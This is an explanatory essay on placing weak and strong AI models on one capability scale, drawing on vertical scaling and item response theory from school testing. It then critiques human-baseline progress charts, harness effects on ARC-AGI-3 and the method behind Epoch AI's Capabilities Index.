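# Measuring Weak and Strong AI Systems on One Capability Scale: Lessons from Vertical Scaling in Education

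## What is a vertical scale, and why would AI evaluation want one?

A vertical scale is a single score scale that covers tests of very different difficulty and test-takers of very different ability. Testing companies build vertical scales for schools so that a child's mathematics scores in grade 3 (age eight or nine) and grade 8 (thirteen or fourteen) are on the same scale, although she answered quite different questions in the two years. Moses (2025), in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, traces the idea to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who in 1925 placed the Binet–Simon intelligence tests, which were grouped by age, on one continuous scale. He could then see that the questions were crowded together at some levels and scarce at others.

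AI researchers have run into the same problem. They compare AI models mostly by means of benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark gives little information about two models that both fail nearly all of it, or that both pass nearly all of it, and models improve so quickly that a benchmark's useful life is often only a few years. Take four invented models and three invented benchmarks of 100 open-ended questions each, with these expected scores:

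| | Easy benchmark | Middle benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early model 1 | 26.9% | 4.7% | 0.4% |
| Early model 2 | 50.0% | 11.9% | 1.1% |
| Late model 1 | 98.2% | 88.1% | 37.8% |
| Late model 2 | 99.3% | 95.3% | 62.2% |

On the easy benchmark, the two early models are 23 points apart and the two late models are about one point apart. With 100 questions, that one-point difference is smaller than its standard error of about 1.6 points. On the hard benchmark, the late models are 24 points apart and the early models are less than one point apart. Comparing scores across benchmarks is even more misleading. If people test each model only on the benchmark that is informative at the time, they will record 50% for early model 2 and 37.8% for late model 1, and the weaker model will look stronger.

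The same happens with pupils. Nearly all grade 8 pupils will score near the top of a grade 3 arithmetic paper, and nearly all grade 3 pupils will score near the bottom of a grade 8 algebra paper. So each grade gets its own test, and raw scores can't be compared across grades. Tong and Kolen (2010), in *Scaling*, imagine a pupil who gets 20 of 30 questions right one year and 20 of 30 the next. Those two scores don't show whether she has learned anything. Briggs, in *Vertical Scaling and Growth Using mirt*, a tutorial he wrote with the AI tool Claude Code, simulated 1,000 pupils in each of grades 3 to 6 and made every grade more able than the last. The grade 3 pupils averaged 10.15 right answers out of 20, and the grade 6 pupils averaged 9.74. Similar averages are expected because a competent test developer aims each test at the pupils who will take it.

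### Equating and vertical scaling

Psychometricians, who study educational and psychological measurement, use the word linking for any procedure that puts scores from different tests on one scale. The strictest kind is equating. A testing programme that runs an exam every year writes a new version, or form, each time. The forms follow the same specification but still turn out a little easier or harder than intended, and equating corrects for these differences in difficulty. In Tong and Kolen's example, 20 right answers might convert to a scale score of 14 on an easier form and 15 on a harder one.

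The aim is interchangeable scores, and the conditions are demanding. Moses lists six:

- The two forms measure the same thing.
- Candidates take them under the same conditions.
- Both forms are highly and equally reliable, meaning that scores would come out much the same on a repeat.
- At every level of ability, a candidate has no reason to care which form she gets.
- The conversion comes out the same whichever subgroup of candidates supplies the data.
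- Converting from form X to form Y is the exact inverse of converting from Y to X. This rules out ordinary regression, because the best prediction of Y from X is not the reverse of the best prediction of X from Y.

Moses treats these as aspirations that real exams only approach.

Vertical scaling deliberately drops some of the requirements for equating. Its tests differ in difficulty by design, and the groups taking them differ in ability. A fourth-grader has good reason to care whether she takes the grade 4 or the grade 6 test, because the grade 6 test would measure her badly and include topics she hasn't been taught yet. Equated scores are interchangeable for any purpose, whereas vertically scaled scores support only the narrower claim that two test-takers are at about the same level. The growth that a vertical scale shows also depends partly on how its builders made it. Moses concludes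 that scores from different tests on a vertical scale are not interchangeable.

AI benchmarks arguably have less in common with each other than school tests from different grades do. Grade 3 and grade 8 mathematics tests belong to one curriculum, while a benchmark of competition mathematics and a benchmark of software repair come from different people with different purposes. The closest thing in education to linking such benchmarks is a concordance, a table that matches scores on two separately designed exams, such as the SAT and the ACT, the two American college admission tests. Moses reports that the match between ACT and SAT totals differs between female and male candidates, largely because mathematics makes up a quarter of the ACT total and half of the SAT total. A scale that joins AI benchmarks has to handle both the wide range of difficulty found in vertical scaling and the mixed content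 found in concordances.

### Item response theory

Most existing vertical scales use item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models that predict success on a question from the test-taker's ability and the question's properties. A raw score depends on both how able the test-taker was and how hard the questions were, whereas IRT estimates the two separately. It places each test-taker's capability C and each question's difficulty D on the same scale, and the chance of a right answer depends on the gap between them.

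In the simplest version, the one-parameter model,

P = σ(C − D), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. When capability equals difficulty, the gap is zero and P is one half. Each extra unit of capability multiplies the odds of success by e, about 2.7. This is usually called the Rasch model, after Georg Rasch, who proposed it in 1960.

Here is one case by hand. Suppose late model 2 has a capability of 5 and the hard benchmark has a difficulty of 4.5. The gap is 0.5. Then e^(−0.5) is 0.607, and 1 divided by 1.607 is 0.622, which is the 62.2% in the bottom right corner of the table above. The whole table comes from this formula, with capabilities of −1, 0, 4 and 5 and difficulties of 0, 2 and 4.5. (It treats all the questions in a benchmark as equally hard, which real ones are not.)

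The formula also accounts for saturation. The curve's slope is P(1 − P), which is 0.25 at a score of 50% and just under 0.01 at 99%. The same small improvement in capability therefore moves the score about 25 times less at 99% than at 50%.

The two-parameter model adds a slope, also called discrimination:

P = σ(a(C − D)).

The larger a is, the more sharply the chance of success rises as capability passes the difficulty. When capability exceeds difficulty by 0.5, a slope of 2 gives a 73% chance of success and a slope of 0.5 gives 56%. For its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the research organisation Epoch AI fits this curve to whole benchmarks instead of single questions.

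Curves with different slopes cross, so no single ranking of questions by difficulty holds for every test-taker. For example, one question might have difficulty 1 and slope 2, and another difficulty 0.5 and slope 0.5. A test-taker with capability −1 has a 2% chance of answering the first correctly and a 32% chance on the second. At capability 3, the chances are 98% and 78%.

Slopes also affect how much each right answer counts toward the score. Under the one-parameter model, the number of right answers contains all the information in the data about a test-taker's capability. Under the two-parameter model, as Moses explains, the best estimate weights each right answer by the slope of its question. This creates a fairness problem for pupils, who cannot know which questions carry more weight. In an AI index, a benchmark with a steep slope affects the result more than one with a gentle slope,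 however important people think its subject is.

The three-parameter model allows for guessing:

P = c + (1 − c) σ(a(C − D)).

Here c is the floor of the curve, around 0.25 for a question with four options. The 62.2% from the worked example becomes 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.622, or about 72%, and a very weak test-taker scores about 25% instead of zero.

Nobody observes C, D or a directly, so software estimates them by maximum likelihood, which means finding the values that make the actual pattern of right and wrong answers most probable. This method gives no finite capability estimate for a test-taker who gets everything right, because a higher capability always fits a perfect score a little better. A score of zero causes the same problem in the other direction.

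Vertical scaling depends mainly on two assumptions, that one number is enough to describe each test-taker's performance and that a question has the same difficulty for everyone. Moses calls such assumptions strong and potentially unrealistic when test-takers span many ages and grades. They are probably no safer across several generations of AI models, which differ in more than strength.

### Where the zero and the unit come from

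Only the product a(C − D) enters the formula, so the scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary. Adding 100 to every capability and difficulty doesn't change the gaps between them. Multiplying every capability and difficulty by 10 and dividing every slope by 10 doesn't change the product. With both changes, a model with capability 5 on a benchmark with difficulty 4.5 and slope 1 becomes a model with capability 150 on a benchmark with difficulty 145 and slope 0.1. The expected score is the same, so the two descriptions can't be told apart with any amount of data.

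Whoever builds the scale therefore has to choose its zero point and unit. When Briggs fits all four grades together, he sets the grade 3 pupils' average to zero and their standard deviation to one. Other analysts set the average difficulty of the questions to zero. The builders of an AI scale can pick one reference benchmark and fix its difficulty and slope at chosen values. Testing companies usually rescale their results again before publishing them. The SAT runs from 200 to 800, and Moses notes that a range like this discourages people from guessing how many questions lie behind a score.

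So a score of zero does not mean no capability, and a score of 150 does not mean 50% more capability than a score of 100. Scores from two separate analyses aren't directly comparable either, even when both follow the same rule. For example, setting the average pupil at zero puts zero at a higher point on the line for fourth-graders than for third-graders.

### How to join two tests

To bring the two zeros together, the tests need something in common.

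Schools usually use common questions, giving neighbouring grades different tests that share a block of questions called the anchor. In a small simulation by Briggs, 49% of third-graders and 65% of fourth-graders got the same question right. Because the question was the same, the difference had to come from the pupils, and ten such questions together gave an estimate of the gap between the two grades. For equating, Moses repeats a long-standing rule that an anchor should have at least 20 questions or a fifth of the test.

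Common test-takers can also link two tests. The same people sit both, so any difference in their results comes from the tests. This is awkward with pupils because they get tired and the first test gives them practice for the second. An AI model does not tire, and running it on one benchmark normally doesn't change it in a way that could help it on the next, though the questions may leak into the training data of a later model. Since separate benchmarks rarely share questions, shared models are the natural anchor for an AI scale.

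The equivalent-groups design needs neither, because the tester splits one grade at random, gives each half a different test and relies on chance to make the halves alike. Tong and Kolen say that vertical scales seldom use this design, because it forces pupils to take a test meant for another grade. It is even less useful for AI, where there is no large population of models to split at random.

A more ambitious design is the scaling test, in which pupils in every grade take one special test covering the whole range, in addition to the test for their own grade. The Iowa Tests of Basic Skills, a long-running American school test, uses it. Tong and Kolen regard it as the hardest design to carry out, and pupils can meet many questions that don't suit their grade, but it is the only school design that puts pupils of all grades in order on a single test. The other designs compare adjacent grades,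 so to compare grade 7 with grade 5, an analyst links grade 7 to grade 6 and then grade 6 to grade 5.

### Three ways of fitting the scale

There are three ways to turn the collected data into one scale. Briggs's larger simulation shows two of them. He used 50 questions and gave 20 to each grade, with 10 shared between each pair of adjacent grades.

The first way is to fit each grade separately, then align the results. Each fit sets its own grade's average at zero, so the ten questions that grades 3 and 4 share look easier on the grade 4 scale than on the grade 3 scale, by 0.817 units on average. Shifting the grade 4 results up by that amount puts them on the grade 3 scale. The shifts are 0.567 between grades 4 and 5 and 0.401 between grades 5 and 6. Together, the three shifts put the average sixth-grader 1.785 units above the average third-grader.

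The second way is joint fitting. Briggs put all 4,000 pupils in one table with 50 columns, where 60% of the cells were blank because no pupil saw every question. Briggs then estimated everything at once, with a single difficulty for each question. A table of AI models and benchmarks looks much the same and also has blank cells.

| Grade | True average | Average right answers out of 20 | Separate fits, then aligned | Joint fit |
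|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.0 | 10.15 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 10.52 | 0.816 | 0.813 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 10.29 | 1.384 | 1.380 |
| 6 | 1.8 | 9.74 | 1.785 | 1.781 |

Both methods recover a growth pattern that can't be seen in the raw scores. But Briggs generated the answers from the Rasch model and then fitted the same model to them, so the exercise shows only that the arithmetic works when the model's assumptions are true.

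The choice matters more with real pupils. According to Tong and Kolen, joint fitting uses the most information and gives more stable links when the IRT model holds, but several studies found separate fitting more accurate when it does not. Separate fitting also gives two estimates for every shared question, one from each grade, so the analyst can more easily spot a question that works differently in one grade. Joint fitting forces the two estimates to be equal, which can hide the problem.

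The third way is to hold the anchors fixed. The analyst takes the difficulties and slopes of the shared questions from an earlier fit and keeps them constant while estimating everything new. *A comparison of calibration methods and proficiency estimators* (2007), a University of Iowa dissertation, studied a version of this alongside joint and separate fitting. The method is attractive for a scale that keeps growing because adding new benchmarks leaves the scale under the old scores unchanged, whereas a new joint fit can change every published score. The drawback is that any error in the old anchor values carries into all later estimates.

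### How school scales have failed

Moses passes on two descriptions of vertical scales from the psychometrician Wendy Yen: a "folding ruler" and a "ruler that bends". School testing has documented these failures:

- Thin or badly placed anchors distort the distance between groups: with real mathematics results from grades 3 to 7, *Growth across Grades and Common Item Grade Alignment in Vertical Scaling* reports much larger gains between grades when the shared questions come from the upper grade than when they come from the lower one.
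- Floor effects set in when pupils are so weak for a test that they all score about the same, and their results no longer show who is ahead of whom.
- Construct shift is a change in what the tests measure along the scale, as when a topic like whole-number division fills the lessons of grades 3 and 4 and then gives way to other material.
- Shrinkage is a narrowing of the spread of scores from lower to higher grades, which may come from the method and not from the pupils.
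- The spacing between grades depends on the method, and in the procedure behind the Iowa tests the developers even decide in advance how far apart the typical pupils of successive grades should lie.
- Linking error builds up along a chain, so that the position of Briggs's sixth-graders carries the errors of three links.

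## What do charts of benchmarks reaching human level show?

Most readers will have seen a chart of AI progress that is simpler than a capability scale. It has years along the bottom and a line for each benchmark, which shows the best AI score rising towards a horizontal line for human performance. Most of the benchmark lines reach or cross the human line, and the lines for newer benchmarks tend to get there faster.

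Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, drew a well-known chart of this kind to show how quickly benchmarks were becoming too easy for models. They wrote that models had once taken decades to pass estimates of human performance but now took only a few years on newer datasets. Their remedy was a website where people keep writing new questions that current models get wrong. Kiela and three co-authors extended the data in 2023. Our World in Data plots the extended data in *Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human performance*, which covers twelve benchmarks, from handwritten digits to programming problems, and ends in 2023.

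The most current chart, in the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, plots eleven benchmarks from 2012 to 2025. Models are at or above the human line on the older tests, such as ImageNet (recognising objects in photographs), SuperGLUE (understanding English) and MMLU (exam questions in many subjects). They have reached or approached it on GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), MMMU (college questions with diagrams and tables) and AIME (competition mathematics). They are still below it on OSWorld (operating a computer) and SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software). The SWE-bench Verified line rose from about 60% in 2024 to close to 100% in 2025. These must be percentages of the human score, because the best raw score in the same report is 76.8%, for February 2026.

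### The arithmetic behind the lines

Benchmarks have different starting scores and different human scores, so whoever draws the chart has to rescale them. The usual formula is

progress = (score − first score) / (human score − first score).

The first model gets 0 and the human gets 1. Kiela and colleagues subtract 1, so their lines run from −1 to 0. Our World in Data then multiplies by 100, so its lines run from −100 to 0.

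Suppose the first model on a benchmark scored 40%, people score 90%, and a new model scores 65%. The new model's progress is (65 − 40) / (90 − 40), or 50%, so it appears on the chart halfway to human level.

The answer changes if we measure the same distance in log-odds. The log-odds of a score p is ln(p / (1 − p)), and in the one-parameter IRT model it equals the gap between capability and difficulty, so it rises in step with capability. A score of 40% is −0.41 in log-odds, 65% is 0.62 and 90% is 2.20. The new model has covered 1.02 of the 2.60 units, which is about 39% of the way. It would need a score of 71% to be halfway. (This treats all the questions as equally hard, as the earlier examples did.)

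The result also depends heavily on the two endpoints. If the first recorded model had scored 60% instead of 40%, the same 65% would count as 17% progress. If the first model's score stayed at 40% but the human score were 80%, it would count as 63%.

Stanford HAI instead ignores the first score and divides the best model's score by the human score, so the 65% becomes 72% of human level. Under this rule, a model that guesses on a four-option test where people score 80% gets 31% of human level on average. The highest possible value also differs between benchmarks. A perfect model would reach 123% on GPQA Diamond, where human experts scored 81.2%, and 113% on MMMU, where the human score is 88.6%.

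### Why the lines don't share a scale

Each line on the chart has its own unit, the distance between one early model's score and one group of people's score, so the chart gives no reason to think that a model halfway up one line is about as capable as a model halfway up another. Linking two tests requires shared questions or shared test-takers. The chart keeps only the best score on each benchmark, and each of those scores may come from a different model. The leaderboards behind the chart often do have models in common, but the chart leaves that information out.

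The slopes can be misleading. Suppose the best model gains one unit every year on a true capability scale, and human capability is 3. If a benchmark launches when the best model is at −1, its line takes four years to reach the human level. If a harder benchmark launches three years later, when the best model is at 2, its line takes one year. Progress seems to have become four times as fast, although its rate never changed. So steeper lines alone are weak evidence that AI progress is speeding up.

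In this example both lines have to reach human level in the same year. If one number described everybody's performance, a model with the same capability as a person would match her on every test, easy or hard. But real lines reach human level years apart. Models were already at the top of SuperGLUE when Kiela and colleagues wrote in 2021, and they passed the experts on GPQA Diamond only in late 2024. Either different people set the two human baselines or the two benchmarks call for different skills, and probably both are true.

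These charts also depend on which benchmarks they include. People build benchmarks to be hard for the models of their day, so a new line starts low by design. The GLUE paper described solving that benchmark, SuperGLUE's predecessor, as beyond the language methods of 2018, and models saturated it within a year. BIG-Bench Hard consists of tasks chosen because models had done worse than people on them.

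A benchmark without a human score can't appear on Stanford HAI's chart. The review *Measuring what Matters* (2025) counted 146 benchmark papers with a human baseline and 305 without one. The chart also omits some benchmarks that have a human score, such as ClockBench, a test of reading analogue clocks. People score about 90% on it, and the best model scored 50.6% in March 2026, so its line would be well below the human level. Because of these omissions, theRATIO of the chart's eleven lines that are above the human level doesn't show what share of human skills AI has matched.

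### Who sets the human line?

"Human performance" sounds like a single thing, but these four benchmarks from the AI Index all define it differently:

| Benchmark | Whose score counts as human | Human score | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Expert validators | 81.2% | 93.0% |
| MMMU | The best human expert | 88.6% | 88.2% |
| LongBench v2 (long documents) | Experts with a 15-minute limit | 53.7% | 57.7% |
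| ARC-AGI-2 (grid puzzles) | The average test-taker, or the whole panel | 60% or 100% | 84.6% |

On MMMU, a model has to beat the best expert, which is harder than beating a typical one. On LongBench v2, the experts might have done much better if they had been given an hour. The appendix to Stanford HAI's technical chapter does not list the human scores behind the eleven lines or the people who earned them.

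The clearest case is ARC-AGI-2, one of a series of puzzle benchmarks from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation in which the solver has to work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the foundation tried every ARC-AGI-2 task on people, more than 400 in total and none with special training, to make sure that humans could solve them all. The average test-taker scored 60%, but each task was solved by at least two people. Similarly, if five people each solve a different three of five puzzles, they average 60% but can solve all five as a group. The best model scored 84.6%, which is far above human level if that means the average person's 60%, but about 15 points below it if that means the 100% that people solved as a group.

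Researchers have criticised the usual practice for some time. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) argues that the people tested are often whoever was easy to recruit, such as graduate students or the researchers' collaborators. It cites a review that found small samples, human scores with no margin of error, and comparisons in which people and models had answered different sets of questions. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, asks developers to state how many people took part, how they were recruited, and what qualifications and resources they had. A developer without a human baseline has to explain why.

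Even with better reporting, evaluators must still decide which humans to compare AI systems with. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who get the same instructions, response format and tools as the AI system. That sample seems sensible for everyday reasoning, but it would set a very low bar for graduate-level physics, where experts are the more useful comparison. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* proposes replacing the single human-level line with a separate scale for each capability, with norms from human populations, so that a score shows where a system stands among people.

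Even a careful human score covers only the questions in the benchmark. Kiela and colleagues wrote of the "narrow criteria used to define human performance" and had evidence that these criteria were too narrow. The best models scored above 90% on two standard tests of whether one sentence follows from another. But when people wrote successive rounds of new questions of the same kind to fool the models, the models scored no higher than 50% on the later rounds. These low scores somewhat overstate the models' weakness, because the writers were looking for mistakes. Still, matching people on the standard tests clearly didn't mean the models had matched them at the task.

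### One model, two scores on the same day

The model's score also depends on test conditions, as ARC-AGI-3, the next benchmark in the series, showed in September 2026. It consists of small turn-based games with no instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people. In March 2026 the best AI systems scored below 1%.

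ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI's new model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. A harness is the software that connects a model to the games and controls what it can remember. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's private reasoning between moves and to condense long histories. The harness affected the score more than reasoning effort did. With the adapter and reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7%, 34 points above its best score with the Standard harness.

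OpenAI had found the same effect in an older model two months earlier. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games once it could keep its reasoning and condense its history. The official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. This matters for trends because it is easy to compare scores across harnesses by accident. According to *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, by the technology news site TNW, the comparison that spread was 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and TNW had published it too. But the 7.8% came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%, which is still an enormous gain but much smaller than the headline one.

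*On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) cites research on why people and models need carefully matched conditions, but it isn't obvious which harness better matches the conditions people play under. A person playing a game remembers what she was thinking a minute ago, which is a reason to use the adapter. ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because it treats all companies' models alike and because, in ARC Prize's view, a future general AI should be able to cope with it. Both choices seem reasonable, since the adapter suits a comparison with humans and the Standard harness suits a comparison between models.

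To set the human baseline for ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among the players who completed each level. That median excludes people who gave up, and half of those who finished needed at least that many actions, so the typical person does not score 100%. OpenAI, which has an interest in a lower human baseline, estimated from the gameplay logs that the average tester scored 48%. Astra matched ARC Prize's baseline on only one of the two harnesses, but if the 48% figure also holds for the non-public games on which Astra was tested, it beat the average person on both.

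### How long a test lasts

The chart is much better evidence about benchmarks than about models. It shows roughly how long each benchmark lasted before the best models matched its human score, and the lines don't need a common unit to show this. GLUE lasted about a year. GPQA came out in 2023, and a model passed its expert score in late 2024. ARC-AGI-1, the first of the puzzle series, lasted from 2019 to 2024, while the top score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from below 1% to at least 62.7% in six months.

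These lifetimes are approximate, because a test can stop being useful before or after models reach human level. The best model on LongBench v2 has passed the experts but still gets more than 40% of the questions wrong, so the test has plenty of room to measure further improvement. Models were still below the human line on SWE-bench Verified at the end of 2025, but the ten best entries in February 2026 all scored between 70.8% and 76.8%, so the test did little to separate them.

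Saturation can be defined without comparing models to humans. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) adopts a definition from earlier work, under which a benchmark is saturated when its top models have hit a ceiling and are statistically indistinguishable. The saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores, adjusted for the number of questions. An R of 0.3 gives an index of 0.91, which counts as very high saturation, and an R of 2.2 gives less than 0.01, which counts as very low.

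By either definition, tests saturate quickly, so an early model and a recent one seldom both have an informative score on the same test.

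## How do statistical indices put old and new models on one scale?

It is still possible to compare an early model with a recent one if some of the models released between them took both old tests and new ones. A statistical index does this for a large table of scores by fitting one equation to all of them together. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the ECI. Their equation is

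score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)).

This is the two-parameter IRT curve for model m, with a whole benchmark b in place of a single question and α_b as the benchmark's slope.

For a whole benchmark, the slope reflects how widely its tasks vary in difficulty. Suppose every question on two benchmarks follows the one-parameter curve. All the questions on the first have difficulty 4, while half of those on the second have difficulty 1 and half have difficulty 7. A model with capability 4 scores 50% on both. A model with capability 6 scores 88% on the first but only 63% on the second, because it still fails most of the harder half. The second benchmark therefore has a gentler slope and takes much longer to saturate.

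The equation doesn't include release date, model size or computing power. So when Ho and colleagues find that capability has risen over time, that result comes from the scores rather than from an assumption in the equation.

### A small example with a missing score

Here are three invented models and two invented benchmarks. Model C is the newest, and nobody ran it on the old benchmark.

| | Old benchmark | New benchmark |
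|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 12% |
| Model B | 88% | 27% |
| Model C | no score | 73% |

We have to choose a zero and a unit for the scale, so we set the old benchmark's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. A model's capability is then the log-odds of its score on that benchmark, which rounds to 0 for model A and 2 for model B.

We can now place the new benchmark on the scale using the two models that took both benchmarks. On the new one, model A scored 12%, which is −2 in log-odds, and model B scored 27%, which is −1. Model B is two units more capable than model A and its log-odds are one unit higher, so the new benchmark has a slope of 0.5. Model A's capability is 0, so −2 = 0.5 × (0 − D), which gives a difficulty D of 4.

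Model C's score of 73% is +1 in log-odds, so 1 = 0.5 × (C − 4), and its capability is 6. For the blank cell, we'd expect model C to score σ(6), or 99.8%, on the old benchmark.

Simply averaging each model's available scores would give 31%, 57.5% and 73% for models A, B and C. The order is right, but the step from B to C looks smaller than the step from A to B, when it is twice as large on the capability scale. If model B had not been tested on the new benchmark, even the order would be wrong, because B would average 88% and rank above C.

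But joint fitting also has trouble with that second case. Because only model A links the benchmarks, we can't work out the new benchmark's slope, and model C's capability is 3 divided by whatever slope we assume. It would be 3 with a slope of 1 and 6 with a slope of 0.5.

Even with both links in place, model C's position depends heavily on how two weaker models did on a test they mostly failed. If model A had scored 10% on the new benchmark instead of 12%, model C's estimated capability would be 5.3 instead of 6.

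### Fitting 1,324 scores

Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four in five of the 6,802 possible model-benchmark pairs had no score. Some scores came from Epoch AI's own tests, which use a consistent set-up, and others came from outside sources, where prompts and software often varied from model to model. The researchers dropped any model with scores on three benchmarks or fewer, because such a model does little to link the benchmarks.

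The small example had five scores and five unknowns, so the equation fitted perfectly. The real table has about five scores for every unknown, and no set of values can reproduce them all, so Ho and colleagues use least squares. The software adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes to make the sum of the squared differences between actual and predicted scores as small as possible. Blank cells add nothing to the sum, so a model is not penalized for missing a test. The fit takes a few seconds.

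The researchers add an L2 penalty, which grows with the square of the estimates, to this sum at a strength of 0.1. The penalty keeps the capability estimate finite even for a model with perfect scores, because raising the estimate eventually adds more to the penalty than it gains in fit. The penalty may also pull the two ends of the scale closer together.

They set the scale's zero and unit by giving difficulty 0 and slope 1 to WinoGrande, a 2019 test of everyday reasoning about short sentences. The choice of WinoGrande is arbitrary. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

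One number per model is a simplification, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge. The equation explains on average 81% of the variation in scores for benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% for those with more than 25. The errors differ by company. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Google's Gemini models did better. The companies have probably concentrated on different skills, and a single capability number averages over those differences.

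Still, benchmarks tend to rank models similarly. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. This is decent support for a general scale, but a model could still be much better at some tasks than others.

### Why average scores and not single questions?

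School scales use students' right and wrong answers to each question. For many benchmarks, nobody has released the answers to individual questions, so Ho and colleagues use each model's average score on each benchmark instead. This let them include far more benchmarks, over a wider range of difficulty, than earlier attempts to apply IRT to language models.

The drawback is that the weights are somewhat arbitrary. The least-squares sum counts a model's average over about 16,000 MMLU questions as one score, and it would count an average over a 50-question benchmark the same way. Yet at 50% correct, the sampling error is about 0.4 percentage points for MMLU and 7 points for the smaller benchmark.

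Splitting a benchmark also changes the result. Suppose a model's maths score alone gives a capability estimate of 6, its coding score alone gives 4, and the two benchmarks have equal slopes. Using both scores gives an estimate of about 5. If someone splits the maths benchmark into odd and even questions and enters the halves separately, maths counts twice and the estimate rises to about 5.3, even though the model has answered no new questions. Ho and colleagues describe this problem and would like to fit individual questions once enough data exist.

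The problem occurs in practice. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* contains ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, OSWorld and OSWorld 2.0, and CL-bench and CL-bench Life. The benchmarks in each pair have different questions, so the second adds information. But whatever skill the two share gets extra weight in the index because the first benchmark's developers made a sequel.

If an index uses data on individual questions, splitting a benchmark makes no difference, because the questions stay the same. But someone still has to choose the weights. If every question counted equally, MMLU would have 320 times the weight of a 50-question benchmark.

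### How Epoch AI builds the published index

Since the paper, Epoch AI has started fitting the same equation with Bayesian statistics, according to its *Methodology*. This gives a range of plausible values for each capability, difficulty and slope instead of a single best value. A model's ECI is the average of the plausible values for its capability, and the published 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of those values.

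The new method also weights misses differently. Least squares gives a ten-point miss the same weight at every expected score. Epoch AI now assumes that scores vary less near 0% and 100% than in the middle, so a ten-point miss counts for more at an expected score of 95%, where the typical deviation is a bit under half of what it is at 50%. The software also estimates each benchmark's noise level from the data, so a benchmark whose results often stray from the curve has less influence. The new method drops the L2 penalty and starts by assuming that all capabilities within a very wide range are equally likely.

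Epoch AI adjusts the raw scores before fitting. On multiple-choice benchmarks, it rescales them so that random guessing counts as zero. With four options, a raw score of 62.5% becomes 50%, because it is halfway between 25% and 100%. On benchmarks with known mistakes, Epoch AI also rescales scores so that the best achievable score counts as 100%. The first version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, had errors in 43% of the problems in Tiers 1–3. The best possible score was therefore 57%, so a raw score of 28.5% becomes 50%.

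For a model tested at several levels of reasoning effort, Epoch AI uses the highest score on each benchmark. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to enter the index, because scores outside that range give little information about its capability.

The last step is to choose convenient numbers. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and puts every other model on the straight line through those two points. (At the index's launch, the 150 belonged to GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort.) In the Rosetta Stone paper, the two models are 0.84 units apart, so one of the paper's units is worth about 24 ECI points. That makes it possible to compare the paper's results with the index of early September 2026, for which Epoch AI gives a full table of scores:

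| Model | Capability in the paper | Converted to ECI points | ECI, September 2026 (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 1.40 | 120.2 | 119.5 (113.4–123.8) |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 125.0 | 126.2 (120.8–130.1) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 1.81 | 130 | 130 (fixed) |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 | 136.7 | 137.6 (134.9–139.4) |
| o1 | 2.28 | 141.2 | 142.7 (140.9–143.7) |
| o3 | 2.51 | 146.7 | 147.1 (145.3–148.5) |
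| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 150 | 150 (fixed) |

The two fits agree well. None of these models' scores moved by more than 1.5 points after Epoch AI changed the fitting method and added many benchmarks. Because the fits share much of their data, their agreement is evidence that the method is stable but doesn't show that the scores are right.

The two fixed models have no interval, although their capability isn't known exactly. Epoch AI explains that every other interval describes a position relative to those two. The intervals are therefore narrow near the fixed models and wide far from them. GPT-5.1, at 149.6, has an interval about 2 points wide, while LLaMA-65B, an early 2023 model at 109.7, has one more than 12 points wide. The weakest model in the table, a small chatbot called StableLM-Tuned-Alpha-7B, scores 54.3, with an interval from 32.6 to 71.8.

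Claude Fable 5 at 162.5 (159.3–165.8), GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.7 (159.0–164.9) and Claude Opus 5 at 161.6 (158.9–164.7) are at the top of the same table, but the data don't clearly separate them. The table predates GPT-6 Astra. The newsletter writer Zvi reported in *AI #195* that that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was level with Claude Fable 5.2 on the ECI by November 2026.

The index grew from 41 benchmarks in June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, to 59 by September, with published scores for 264 models. Epoch AI runs 13 of the 59 itself, takes scores for 32 from outside leaderboards, and uses AI companies' reports about their own models for the other 14.

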